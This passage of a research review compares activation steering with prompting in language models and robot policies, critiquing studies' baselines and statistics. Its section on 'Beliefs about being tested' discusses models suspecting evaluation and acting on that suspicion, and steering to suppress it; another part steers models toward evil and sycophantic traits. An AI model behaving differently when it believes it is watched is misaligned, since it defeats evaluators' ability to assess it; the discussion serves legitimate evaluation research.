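The mathematics results are more relevant to whether steering can do what prompts cannot, because "solve this correctly" is hardly a useful instruction. Cai and colleagues built the steering vector by comparing correct solutions from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, with attempts by the model being steered. With the best method, each model solved 2 to 9 more of the 280 test problems than it did unsteered. The prompt lowered accuracy in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama it did slightly better than steering. The gains from steering did not carry over consistently to other competitions.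 In Llama, three methods helped on both MATH500 and AMC 2023, but two of them lowered accuracy on AIME 2024. Steering may have reached something that the prompt did not, but a gain of a few problems from one of several methods is not enough to establish that.

### Imitating a prompt from the inside

A prompt works by changing activations, so researchers can measure the change and try to copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte take an answer that a model gave to a prompt with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They run the model on this same answer twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtract the activations at each token i:

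Δᵢ = xᵢ(with instruction) − xᵢ(without instruction)

Δᵢ is the difference the instruction makes to the activation at token i. Adding Δᵢ to the run without the instruction would reproduce the instruction's effect at that layer exactly. Δᵢ was large for some tokens and very small for others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally hard.

They therefore trained a replacement that decides how hard to push from the activation itself:

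x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · d

The direction d is the same for every token, while w and b determine the size of the push. If w · x + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the first token gets a push of 2αd and the second gets none. Training uses only answers in which the instruction worked, and adjusts d, w and b so that the edited activations match the prompted ones. A version called A-PSR makes such an edit at every layer.

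A-PSR did better than prompting in several tests. On AxBench, it scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.12 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. They set the steering strength so that the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. A-PSR scored 83.9 for these traits in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting, and scored about one point higher than prompting in the two Llama models.

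#### How far the two routes overlap

The team measured how far the edited activations were from the prompted ones, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the distance with no edit. For sycophancy in a small Llama model, A-PSR's activations from layer 10 onwards were closer to the prompted ones than those produced by a different prompt with an equivalent instruction. Other traits and models showed similar trends.

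For traits like these, steering and prompting overlap almost completely. The edited activations presumably still don't match those of any prompt exactly, as in Mishra and colleagues' theorem. But the mismatch is smaller than that between the activations from two wordings of the same request, so it is little evidence of whether a prompt could produce the same behaviour.

A-PSR learned from prompted answers, so prompts had already produced the behaviour at least some of the time. Its lead over prompting therefore isn't evidence of unpromptable behaviour either, and probably comes from training only on the successes and from having a strength that engineers can raise. The same limit applies to many ordinary steering vectors, including those Bas and Novak used and those for exact constraints in *RealControlBench*, because researchers calculated them from the effects of prompts. A direction derived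 from unlabelled activations or from the model's observed behaviour is more likely to produce something that prompts can't.

Steering and prompting overlap less on formatting instructions, where prompts can do more. For several types of instruction, training barely brought the edited activations closer to the prompted ones. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that edits along a single direction can't capture what the prompt does for these types. Five of the 12 types also take a value, such as the number of sections to write, which one direction with one strength isn't designed to express. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained A-PSR to make the right answers more likely instead of matching activations, it scored within four points of prompting or slightly above it in three models, but 14 points below it in Gemma-2-9B.

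#### Steering on top of a prompt

In these formatting tests, combining the instruction with the edit worked better than either alone. The instruction alone succeeded 62% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a single-layer version of the edit raised the range to 83% to 93%. Every model gained at least 7 points. Mistral-7B had the largest gain, 24 points, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

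This is good evidence that steering can make a model follow instructions more reliably. A comparison with a more insistent prompt would strengthen it, because repeating the instruction after the question, or asking the model to check its answer before finishing, might produce some of the same improvement.

#### Which tokens need the push

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, also find that steering every token equally is wasteful. They fix the share of tokens that a method may steer, then compare ways of choosing them. One method measures each token's activation along the steering direction and steers the tokens furthest from the target. Another adds a running average of recent shortfalls, so it intervenes more often when the text has been drifting for a while than when a single word is off.

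When all the methods steered the same number of tokens, these two changed the model's behaviour most and best preserved fluency. The direction and strength were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of tokens. Some of the poor results for steering in earlier comparisons may therefore have occurred because researchers applied it crudely. But the experiment compared only ways of steering, so we can't tell from it whether the better ones would beat a prompt.

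### Counting the side effects

The AxBench score covers relevance and fluency but omits much else that steering can damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They averaged 11 measures of damage and plotted the average against how strongly the answers expressed the target concept.

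No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the better of two prompts without also doing more damage. A-PSR expressed it more strongly, but its average loss on Gemma-2-9B was 0.12 on measures that each span a range of 1. The figures for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, given as changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scale, show this trade-off.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
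|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The fixed template achieved less than the tailored prompt and reduced relevance by almost three times as much, so a study that used only the template would have made steering look better. The tailored prompt may not be the best possible one. An instruction to mention the concept in every sentence would probably raise the first number and lower relevance, much as A-PSR does.

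Yang and colleagues acknowledge that steering still has the advantage of adjustable strength. An engineer can raise α gradually until the concept is prominent enough, whereas a prompt has no explicit setting for this. People can write "slightly" or "very" in a prompt, but the model may not treat these words as evenly spaced steps. A particular intensity may therefore be easier to reach by steering, even if some prompt could produce it.

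Prompting also carried over better to other languages. The team prepared the methods with English examples and asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, A-PSR kept 92%, and the difference of averages kept 46%.

### Declining to answer

Steering is more promising for getting a model to decline at the right times, because that depends on judgement rather than topic or style. Models often guess when an image doesn't contain the answer to a question. A user can tell a model to decline instead, but the instruction helps only if the model applies it to the right questions.

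Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, looked for SAE features related to the decision to answer or decline in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They assembled 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image. They kept only the questions that the model handled correctly, then found which features were more active when it declined and which were more active when it answered. Steering adds the first group's directions and subtracts the second's. The vector therefore comes from the model's correct decisions, not from an instruction to be cautious.

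The strength of the push depends on the input. If u is the average activation of the declining features at the end of the prompt, the team multiplies the push by

g = σ((u − τ) / T)

where σ is the logistic function. They set τ halfway between the averages of u for the two groups of examples, and T to a quarter of the distance between those averages. An input with the average reading for declined questions then gets σ(2), or 88% of the full push, and one with the average reading for answered questions gets σ(−2), or 12%. So the edit mostly reinforces a tendency to decline that is already present.

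The comparison prompt told the model to respond "unanswerable" if the image lacked the information needed, and not to guess. The first three columns below come from UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They include the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of question. The last three columns come from MM-UPD, where a model gets credit only if it answers a question correctly and declines to answer a matching unanswerable version.

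| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Mean | Correct option missing | Options don't fit question | Question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Prompt | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Both | 4.0% | 95.8% | 7.6% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

On UNK-VQA, the prompt made the model decline almost every question, while steering produced a better balance between answering and declining. But steering improved only slightly on the unsteered model, and accuracy on answerable questions was close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A plain steering vector without an SAE reached 38.2%, so the sparse features added little here.

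On MM-UPD, steering did better than the prompt in only one of the three groups, questions that don't fit the image. In the other two, the prompt did better than steering, and using both was best. Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improves on the prompt in all three groups, but their own results don't show this.

The prompt was also a weak baseline. The team tuned steering separately for each benchmark, choosing the layer, the number of features, the strength, the type of edit and whether to use the gate, from a grid of 216 combinations for LLaVA. The main comparison used one fixed prompt, which warned against guessing but not against declining too often. A prompt that asked the model to answer whenever the image contained enough information might have done much better. The team also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on mathematical questions, where the same kind of prompt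 scored 74.2% on the balanced measure, close to the 77.6% for steering. On questions that required combining several pieces of evidence, neither method improved the model's performance.

It is therefore too early to conclude that a prompt cannot make a model decline only when it should. The study does support the claim that an edit can respond to a signal inside the model, and that this can be more selective than a blunt instruction.

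### Repetitive loops

Repetition is a clearer example of an instruction failing. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes LD3-base, a version of a 27-billion-parameter language model adapted to process text byte by byte. In 46% of its answers, some sequence of eight units appeared more than once. On the same prompts, the rate was 6% for a commercial model and 13% for another open model. Neither a style guide in the system prompt nor repetition penalties during generation helped.

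The prompt baseline was weak here too. LD3-base ignored the style guide, possibly because it follows system prompts poorly in general rather than because prompts can't control repetition. Better tests would use a model that otherwise follows instructions well and would send it a new message after the loop has started.

More training fixed the problem in this case, and steering was not tested. After training on 200 long examples without repetition, the rate of loops on one long Chinese task fell from 20% to zero. Confirming such a drop takes many samples, because if the true rate were still 20%, ten samples would contain no loops about 11% of the time, and three samples about half the time.

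Steering could in principle do the same job if some internal variable keeps a loop going, and an engineer could apply it only after detecting a loop. The edit would have to be small, since strong steering often causes repetition itself, as it did in the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B's philosophical features. A convincing test would compare the edit with a new instruction at the same point in the loop, and with a random edit of the same size, because almost any disturbance might end the loop.

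### Beliefs about being tested

The strongest argument that steering can change something prompts cannot concerns a model's belief that it is being tested. Telling the model that it isn't being tested gives it little reason to change that belief and may even strengthen it. Steering can weaken the model's internal representation of being tested without giving it a new claim to evaluate.

Anthropic's use of steering for this purpose doesn't by itself show that prompting would fail. Telling the model that it isn't being tested is also the weakest prompt to compare against. A tester can instead remove the details that reveal the test, for instance by replacing invented names and implausibly convenient evidence with material from real use. If the model then behaves as it does in ordinary use, a prompt can change its belief, although the prompt had to change the apparent situation instead of describing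 it. Steering would have an advantage only if the model still believed it was being tested after that rewriting, or if realistic material were too hard to obtain.

Success is also hard to measure. A steered model may stop writing that it suspects a test but still act on the suspicion. Researchers therefore need to check whether its behaviour becomes more like its behaviour in real use, and whether random edits of the same size have a similar effect. Otherwise, they could mistake general disruption for a change of belief.

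## What has steering achieved in simulated robots?

In simulation, steering has changed how far a robot arm moves, how high it lifts an object, where it grasps a bottle and whether it attempts a grasp at all. For lift height and the choice of grasp, steering clearly outperformed the few instructions researchers tried. The evidence for the other effects is weaker, mainly because the studies left out some comparisons needed to interpret them.

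### What a rollout adds

In open-loop tests, Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0 and π0-FAST along probe directions on inputs from 50 LIBERO episodes. As they raised the steering strength, the average predicted movement changed gradually and mostly in the expected order, in all three directions and three rotations. The gripper command, which is either open or closed, responded less regularly.

Results in a rollout can differ greatly from results on a single recorded image, because each action affects the next camera image. Jin and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced the activations in OpenVLA's earlier layers with SAE reconstructions. The model typically began to output movements close to zero. The arm stood still, so the next image was the same and the model output another movement close to zero. The robot never recovered, though a test on a single recorded image would have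 shown only one poor prediction.

A rollout also needs several comparisons. Giving the model an instruction that asks for the same change shows whether prompting would have been enough. Steering in a random direction with equal strength shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model, since almost any disturbance can slow an arm or spoil a grasp. Steering should also be compared with filtering or overriding the model's output, which may achieve the same result more simply. Researchers also have to measure task success separately, because a robot can avoid lifting an object too high by failing to pick it up.

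Only one of the five main studies compared steering with instructions in simulation:

| Study | Model | Instruction | Random edit | Output-side method | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* | OpenVLA | no | no | no | no |
| Khan and colleagues | Magma-style | no | no | no | no |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5 | no | only for distance moved | no | no |
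| Buurmeijer and colleagues | π0.5 | yes | no | yes, for lift | yes, for lift |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, OpenVLA | no | yes | no | yes |

### Speed and height in OpenVLA

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* tested clusters of neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow" and "up" on the ten multi-step tasks of LIBERO-Long. The speed tests activated 10 or 20 neurons at strengths from 2 to 20, with 100 rollouts in each setting. Activating the "fast" clusters moved the robot's hand 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" ones, and 148.5% further in the best setting.

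These percentages compare the two edits with each other, so they don't show whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" held it back. The paper calls the effect consistent and reports that all ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes range from −0.09 to 1.42. The negative value suggests that in at least one setting the "slow" cluster moved the hand slightly further than the "fast" cluster did. Even a difference that small can be statistically significant with enough paired measurements.

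For "up", the average displacement was 0.007 when the team edited the first half of the layers, 0.086 when they edited the second half and 0.098 when they edited all layers. Buurmeijer's team found the opposite trend when they steered π0 and π0-FAST with the same strength at different depths. One possible reason is that the neurons' word lists, which were used to choose them, come from the matrix that the model applies after its last layer, so they may describe late neurons better than early ones.

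These numbers also may not measure height, because the paper reports displacement along the y axis, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for vertical movement in LIBERO. The "up" results are therefore good evidence that the neurons affect movement, but weaker evidence that they raise the arm.

Speed and height also pose different control problems. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which applies steering to OpenVLA and X-VLA, treats height as a property of the hand at one moment and speed as a property of its movement across several steps. A controller can check a height limit using only the hand's current position, but checking a speed limit also requires an earlier position.

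### Opening the gripper

Khan and colleagues steered a simpler behaviour, opening the gripper, on one task in the simulator SimplerEnv, where the robot has to put a carrot on a plate. When they added the open-gripper direction at the last action token, the gripper stayed open longer. They show the size of the effect only in a bar chart and don't say how many rollouts it represents. They also don't say whether the robot still delivered the carrot, which matters because it has to close its gripper to carry one.

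The method also replaces the model's activation with the SAE's output instead of adding only the change from steering. The SAE came from a text model, so its reconstruction errors could also affect the gripper. A run with the SAE inserted but no steering would have separated the effect of these errors from the effect of steering, but the paper doesn't report one. The experiment suggests that a feature learned from text can influence a robot's action, but not that it can do so reliably or without harming the task.

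### Hovering over an object and skipping the grasp

Swann and colleagues amplified two features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone. Feature 128 is normally active just before a grasp, and feature 1902 while the robot carries an object to its destination. The researchers started amplifying them at the tenth timestep and continued for the rest of the rollout. The model predicted 50 actions at a time, and the robot carried out five of them before the model processed a new image.

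Amplifying feature 128 made the arm approach the object and then hover above it instead of picking it up. This happened on three tasks: moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, and putting a can of soup in a basket. On the same bowl and soup tasks, and on one with a mug and a plate, amplifying feature 1902 made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the goal. On the soup task, the arm ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

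The March 2026 version of the paper gives no success rates for these tests, so we can't tell how often the effects occurred. Still, the same edit had a similar effect with different objects in different places, and replaying a single recorded movement would be hard-pressed to explain that. The result for feature 1902 is the more convincing of the two. Almost any disturbance might make a policy hesitate over an object and fail to grasp it, but is less likely to make it travel to the correct destination with an empty gripper.

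A comparison with random features in the same tasks would settle much of this. The team did test random features, but to measure how far they displaced the hand. They took ten from each of eight layers and added each one at a strength of 300 in five episodes. The displacement was largest at the first layer of the action expert, fell sharply with depth and was generally smaller in the backbone. So a large movement alone doesn't show that a feature has a particular meaning.

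Under strong steering, the policy generally still approached relevant objects, tried to grasp them or pursued another part of the task, rather than moving the arm at random. Features that the team had classified as memorised sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes apparently replayed movements from training. Many features with a clear interpretation had little effect or an unpredictable one.

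Both highlighted edits also prevented the robot from completing its task. They show that steering along an internal direction can hold a policy in one phase of a movement or make it skip another. Most users would find it more useful to change how the robot performs a task without preventing it from finishing.

### Keeping a lift within limits

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested this kind of change with π0.5. They required the robot to lift an object by no more than 0.10 m, or by at least 0.20 m, while carrying it. They ran each method ten times on each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, for 100 rollouts per method. Their controller, which makes the smallest edit that brings a probe's reading into a target range, satisfied each limit much more often than the unmodified policy and kept task success high. The paper shows the rates only in a chart.

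Instructions made no meaningful difference to the lift. The paper doesn't list their wording, so we can't judge how thorough the search for effective instructions was. But the result fits the idea that the policy learned to lift objects to different heights without learning words for those heights.

The value-vector method, which activates neurons according to their associated words, kept the arm below the upper height limit in about 74% of rollouts but never lifted it high enough to meet the lower limit. The probe may do better because it was trained on measured positions.

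#### Choosing among many candidates

Rejection sampling did surprisingly badly. The team drew between 5 and 100 candidate chunks at a time, and if none satisfied the limit, the robot executed the one that broke it least. Fewer than 10% of rollouts succeeded under either limit.

We can roughly estimate how rare suitable chunks were. Suppose the robot needs a suitable chunk ten times in a row to stay within the limit, and all draws are independent. If fewer than 10% of rollouts succeed, the chance of finding at least one suitable chunk among 100 candidates must be below about 79% each time. That means fewer than about 1.6% of individual chunks were suitable.

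Steering therefore produces higher and lower lifts that the policy can make but very rarely samples in response to the ordinary instruction. This is close to the definition of an unpromptable direction, although the case would be stronger if a wider range of instructions also rarely produced these lifts.

Rejection sampling was also slow. It raised the median time for one run of the model by 16% with 5 candidates and by 583% with 100, even though the team processed the images and the instruction only once and evaluated all the candidates in a batch. Steering added about 1%.

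#### Clipping the commanded motion

Action clipping, a much simpler method, worked well for both heights. It needed no tuning for the upper limit, but the lower limit needed a 4 cm safety margin because the arm can rise only a little in one control step and so had to start correcting early.

Clipping is therefore the better first choice for a plain height limit, because it needs no labelled rollouts, no access to the model's activations and no choice of layer. The lift tests are valuable mainly because height is easy to measure, which makes it clear whether an internal edit works. They don't show that an engineer should use such an edit to enforce a height limit.

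### Raising a bowl by amplifying one feature

Jin and colleagues also changed lift height by scaling SAE features in π0.5's action expert. On each of two bowl-placing tasks, they tested three features that their event-based method had ranked highly and three random ones. They compared each edited rollout with an unedited one from the same starting state.

On one task, multiplying feature 948 by 1.5 raised the bowl's maximum height by 6.1 cm on average, and the robot succeeded in all 30 rollouts. On the other task, steering feature 846 raised it by 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 rollouts. Both effects were much larger than those of feature 21.

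Feature 948 was one of the random features, so a feature evidently does not need a high ranking to control height well. The team singled out these two features after seeing the results, so the effects may be somewhat smaller in a fresh test, but this selection cannot explain all of a 6 or 7 cm increase.

In the second result, feature 846 raised the bowl in a LIBERO-Spatial task, the same group of tasks in which Buurmeijer's team found that instructions barely changed π0.5's lift height. The two studies used different setups, so they can't be compared directly. But two kinds of internal control over lift height have now worked in the same model, and it is the best-supported example of an unpromptable direction in simulation. A direct test would compare feature 846 with a large set of instructions from the same starting states.

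Another test shows why edits need to be compared with random ones. Multiplying feature 628 by 1.5 made the robot lift a carton of milk higher than it did without an edit, but amplifying a random feature by the same factor lifted it 0.4 cm higher still on average, a difference that could be due to chance. With feature 21, however, the bowl rose 2.2 cm higher than with a random feature. It rose only 0.9 cm higher than with no edit, so amplifying the random feature must have reduced the lift by about 1.3 cm.

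#### Breaking a task is easier than adjusting it

In most closed-loop interventions, the team removed features and measured how much the success rate fell. The drops were reproduced on 100 new combinations of task and starting state with three separately trained SAEs, where removing a top-ranked feature from the last layer of the action expert lowered the success rate by 67 to 89 percentage points on average.

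Removing a feature also made the robot fail in some rollouts. In one π0.5 task, the unedited robot finished in 97 steps, but with one feature removed its arm became unstable and it ran out of time at 220 steps. In OpenVLA, removing one feature made the robot fail to locate and grasp a packet of cream cheese. An engineer rarely wants these effects, so the bowl tests, where the robot did the same job in a different way, are more relevant to control.

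### Choosing where to grasp a bottle

Clipping can't easily change how a robot grasps an object, so this is a better test of when steering is worth using. Buurmeijer and colleagues asked π0.5 to pick up a wine bottle in LIBERO and treated a grasp at the base as preferable because it is more stable. They tested each method from 100 starting conditions:

| Method | Grasp at the base | Grasp at the top |
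|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 28% | 72% |
| Better of two prompts | 40% | 60% |
| Value vectors | 3% | 97% |
| Probe-based steering | 73% | 27% |

One prompt emphasised where to grasp, and the other emphasised the direction of approach. If we treat the rollouts as independent, the 12-point gain from the better prompt could be due to chance (p is about 0.07), and picking the better of two slightly exaggerates it. The 33-point gap between steering and that prompt is five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But this compares steering with only two prompts, and a wider search might find a better one.

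The value vectors made the robot use the unwanted grasp almost every time. A direction can therefore strongly affect behavior in the wrong way. Training a probe at least fits the direction to observed grasps.

An engineer who wanted the same result by overriding commands would have to locate the bottle, distinguish its base from its top and plan a new approach. That means building a second perception and planning system alongside the policy's own. Steering uses what the policy has already learned about bottles, and the policy still computes the movement. Steering does require access to the activations and some labelled examples of both grasps.

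Rejection sampling might work better here than it did for lift, since the unmodified policy already chooses the base in 28% of rollouts. But a filter would have to identify the grasp from one chunk of movements, and early in a rollout the movements towards either grasp may look the same. Buurmeijer's team tested rejection sampling only for lift.

Internal steering is thus most useful when a requirement depends on what the robot perceives, the policy already meets it some of the time, and instructions don't reliably get the policy to meet it. The grasp on the bottle satisfies all three conditions in these tests.

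### What a simulator cannot show

Researchers can restart a simulator from exactly the same state and compare rollouts with and without an edit, as Jin's team did with the bowls. This makes a one-centimetre change detectable in 30 rollouts. But the range of scenes is limited. Swann and colleagues count about 20 distinct visual environments for the 40 LIBERO tasks in their training data, and all ten tasks in the "spatial" group share one base scene.

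A policy can succeed in such scenes by learning where objects usually are. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cites tests by Zhou and colleagues in which moving the objects slightly reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached at most 38%. In an example from the same paper, the policy drops the soup on the floor after someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

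This makes the steering results harder to interpret. A direction that seems to mean "grasp the bottle by its base" might instead mean "reach for the place where the base usually is". Both would give the same result while the bottle stays near its training position. To tell them apart, researchers could move the bottle, apply the same edit and check whether the hand follows the bottle. None of the five studies reports such a test in simulation.

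Simulated success rates can also fail to reflect the effects of slow computation. LIBERO normally pauses the scene until the model finishes, so taking seven times as long doesn't lower a method's score. A real object may slip or roll away in that time.

A simulator also only approximates the effects of contact, including friction, flexible materials and the way an object shifts in the gripper, so a grasp that holds in simulation may fail on a wet or unevenly weighted bottle. Mistakes in simulation do no physical damage, and the researchers could reset the scene after the steered arm hit the basket in Swann's soup task.

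## What has steering achieved on physical robots?

On a physical arm, steering made π0.5 take a mug by its handle much more often than prompting did, and made it pick up the intended object out of two in every trial. Steering a different model on another arm lowered the path along which it carried a toy, but did not raise it. These experiments used short tasks and 10 to 50 rollouts per method, which is enough to establish the larger effects but not to measure them precisely or show that failures are rare.

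### Carrying a toy low or high

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* tested value vectors on a UR5, an arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper. One camera sat on the wrist and another overlooked the workspace. The model was π0-FAST, which has 3 billion parameters. It had not been trained on this robot set-up and could not do the tasks at first, so the team fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations.

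The researchers recorded their own demonstrations and deliberately varied the robot's movements in ways the labels did not describe. In 75 demonstrations, the robot put a toy penguin in a basket, carrying it low in 25, at medium height in 25 and high in 25. All 75 were labelled "place penguin in basket". In another 120, the robot moved a toy seal to a blue or white plate at one of three speeds, and the labels named only the plate. The policies therefore learned from every height and speed without learning words for them.

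For each target, such as "low", the team chose six value vectors whose top ten tokens most often included a keyword, and set the corresponding neurons to 10. They compared this with the unmodified policy, six random vectors, and a prompt with the keyword added at the front, such as "low place penguin in basket". They ran 10 rollouts of each variant.

Steering towards "low" produced the lowest paths, and had more effect than adding the word to the prompt. Steering towards "high" and steering with random vectors both gave about the same heights as no steering. The team suggests that the model may already treat its usual path as high. They could check this by comparing the model's paths without steering to the 25 high demonstrations, to see whether they are already near the top of that range.

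The sample may also have been too small to reveal a modest effect. With 10 rollouts per group, a standard test reliably detects only differences larger than about 1.3 standard deviations. The word lists don't explain the asymmetry either, since "low" was the direction that worked even though two of its six vectors also promote the word "high".

The prompt baseline had little chance of success because all 75 penguin recordings had the same label, so nothing in fine-tuning taught the policy to respond to the wording. The experiment is still useful because it shows on a real arm that an edit can control at least some of the variation that the labels left out. The paper gives no success rates, but the robot apparently still finished the task, since the paper plots the height of each steered lift from pickup to release into the basket.

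#### A speed test without a slower robot

To test speed, the team ran the model with every variant at each step but sent only the unsteered action to the robot. They compared how far each variant would have moved the hand. Steering towards "slow" gave the smallest predicted movements, while "fast" again resembled the baseline.

This is an open-loop test on images from a real robot. Its advantage is that every variant gets exactly the same inputs, but the arm never moved under a "slow" edit, so we don't know whether it would have reached the plate more gently or stopped halfway. The paper warns that a cluster of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

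The edit also mixed speed with safety. Three of its six vectors promote words such as "safe" and "safety", and the matching prompt began with "slow safe". So even the predicted slowing may come partly from neurons associated with caution.

### A student reproduction

Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, students at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the same method on OpenVLA in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation*. Their abstract mentions "physical rollouts", but all the rollouts they report took place in the LIBERO simulator, so their work is not evidence about hardware. It is still relevant to the UR5 results because the students counted successes, which the original study did not do in simulation or on the robot.

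The students activated a cluster of neurons associated with "fast" in layer 13. With steering, 1 of 108 rollouts succeeded, compared with 3 of 3 without it. In the steered rollout they describe, the gripper sped across the plate, overshot and repeatedly bumped the bowl it was supposed to pick up. They stopped the full experiment early because of its cost, and concluded that the method may not transfer reliably between models and tasks.

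Three unsteered rollouts are very few, but the gap is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. If steering had no effect, the unsteered rollouts would include three of the four successes in only about two of every 100,000 experiments. The study lacks a comparison with a random cluster, so we can't tell whether the robot failed because it moved too fast or because the edit disrupted the model.

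The students may have changed many more neurons than the original study did. They sorted the layer's neurons into only ten clusters, and OpenVLA has about 11,000 per layer. If they overwrote a whole cluster, they probably changed hundreds of neurons, compared with 10 or 20 in the original speed tests. Their result is therefore a weak test of the original method, but it shows that a robot can move faster, as intended, and still almost never finish its task.

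### Mugs, forks and bowls

Buurmeijer and colleagues ran the most informative hardware tests, using π0.5 on the DROID platform. There were three tasks:

- Pick up a mug of coffee by the handle. If the robot takes it by the rim, one finger of the gripper ends up in the coffee.
- Pick up a banana, not a metal fork, to put in a blender.
- Pick up a glass bowl, not a plastic one, to put in an oven.

The team ran each method 50 times on each task. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted, with 95% intervals in brackets.

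| Method | Mug by the handle | Banana | Glass bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 14% (7–26%) | 52% (39–65%) | 48% (35–61%) |
| Prompting | 46% (33–60%) | 40% (28–54%) | 62% (48–74%) |
| Value vectors | 38% (26–52%) | 64% (50–76%) | 94% (84–98%) |
| Probe-based steering | 74% (60–84%) | 100% (93–100%) | 100% (93–100%) |

The robot grasped a mug, or one of the two objects, in every rollout, so steering changed how or what it grasped without making it drop things. Swann's simulated edits did not achieve this kind of control. But the team did not test the full blender and oven tasks. A rollout counted as successful if the robot handled the selected object, even if it did not put the banana in the blender or the bowl in the oven.

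#### How much could prompting do?

Prompting partly worked for the mug, raising the share of handle grasps by 32 percentage points, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.0005). Steering raised the share by 60 points, 28 more than prompting. The 95% interval for this difference is about 9 to 45 points, so steering's advantage is probably real but could be modest.

Prompting had no clear effect on which object the robot chose. The share of bananas fell by 12 points and the share of glass bowls rose by 14, differences that could easily be due to chance. The paper does not give the wording of the prompts, so the comparison is hard to interpret. If a prompt named the banana and the robot still took the fork in most rollouts, the edit did something that a direct request could not. But if the prompt only asked for something safe to blend, the next test should be a prompt that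 names the banana.

#### Did the edit select an object or a place?

As with the wine bottle in simulation, the edit may have sent the arm to a location rather than to a particular object. The paper does not report whether the objects swapped places between rollouts. If the banana was always on the left, an edit that sent the arm left would also have scored 100%.

This objection applies less to the mug result, because a robot has to approach a handle differently from a rim. But the probe may still have learned one approach path for one position of the mug.

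#### The cheaper method sometimes works

Value vectors succeeded in 47 of 50 rollouts on the bowls, three fewer than the probe. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Value vectors also need no labelled rollouts.

The effects of value vectors are hard to predict. In simulation, they made the preferred grasp of a wine bottle much rarer, but on the real arm they made the preferred grasp of a mug more common. Jin's team found that value vectors for colours had little more effect than random vectors on a physical robot. An engineer could reasonably try value vectors first, but would have to test each cluster on the actual task.

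### What 50 trials can show

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which give the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. If a share p of n rollouts succeeds, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 37 successes out of 50, p is 0.74 and the limits are 60% and 84%. The simpler formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), would give a range of zero width for 50 successes out of 50, as if the test had proved that the robot never fails. The Wilson formula gives a lower limit of n/(n + z²) in this case, which is 50/53.84, or about 93%.

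A perfect score in 50 rollouts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. If the steered robot takes the fork in 2% of attempts on average, it would still get a perfect score in 36% of such tests, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. In a household that uses its blender every day, that robot would take the fork about seven times a year.

Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a team would need about 300 rollouts without a failure, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If each rollout took a minute, including the reset, 3,000 would take 50 hours. A team could do that for one task, but not for every object and kitchen a robot might encounter.

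These calculations also assume that the rollouts are independent and that conditions stay the same. On a physical robot, the light can change, someone can bump a camera, or the person resetting the scene can gradually start placing the mug differently. The team needed the 50 unmodified rollouts to train the probes, so they must have recorded them before the steered ones, and some of the difference between the two sets could come from such changes. That is unlikely to explain a jump from 14% to 74%, but it could matter for smaller differences. Alternating prompted and steered rollouts would protect the comparison between prompting and steering from this problem.

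### Features found in real recordings

Swann and colleagues found features in DROID's recordings of real robots, but the March 2026 version of their paper tests steering only in LIBERO and lists the lack of a hardware evaluation as a limitation. Buurmeijer and colleagues mention no robot trials when they describe the later conference paper.

Some of the DROID features would be good candidates for a hardware test. Feature 586, for example, is about twice as active when the gripper pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate, a towel or the handle of a utensil, as when it grasps a can or a block. Amplifying the feature while a real arm picks up a block would show whether it causes a narrower grip or is only active during one.

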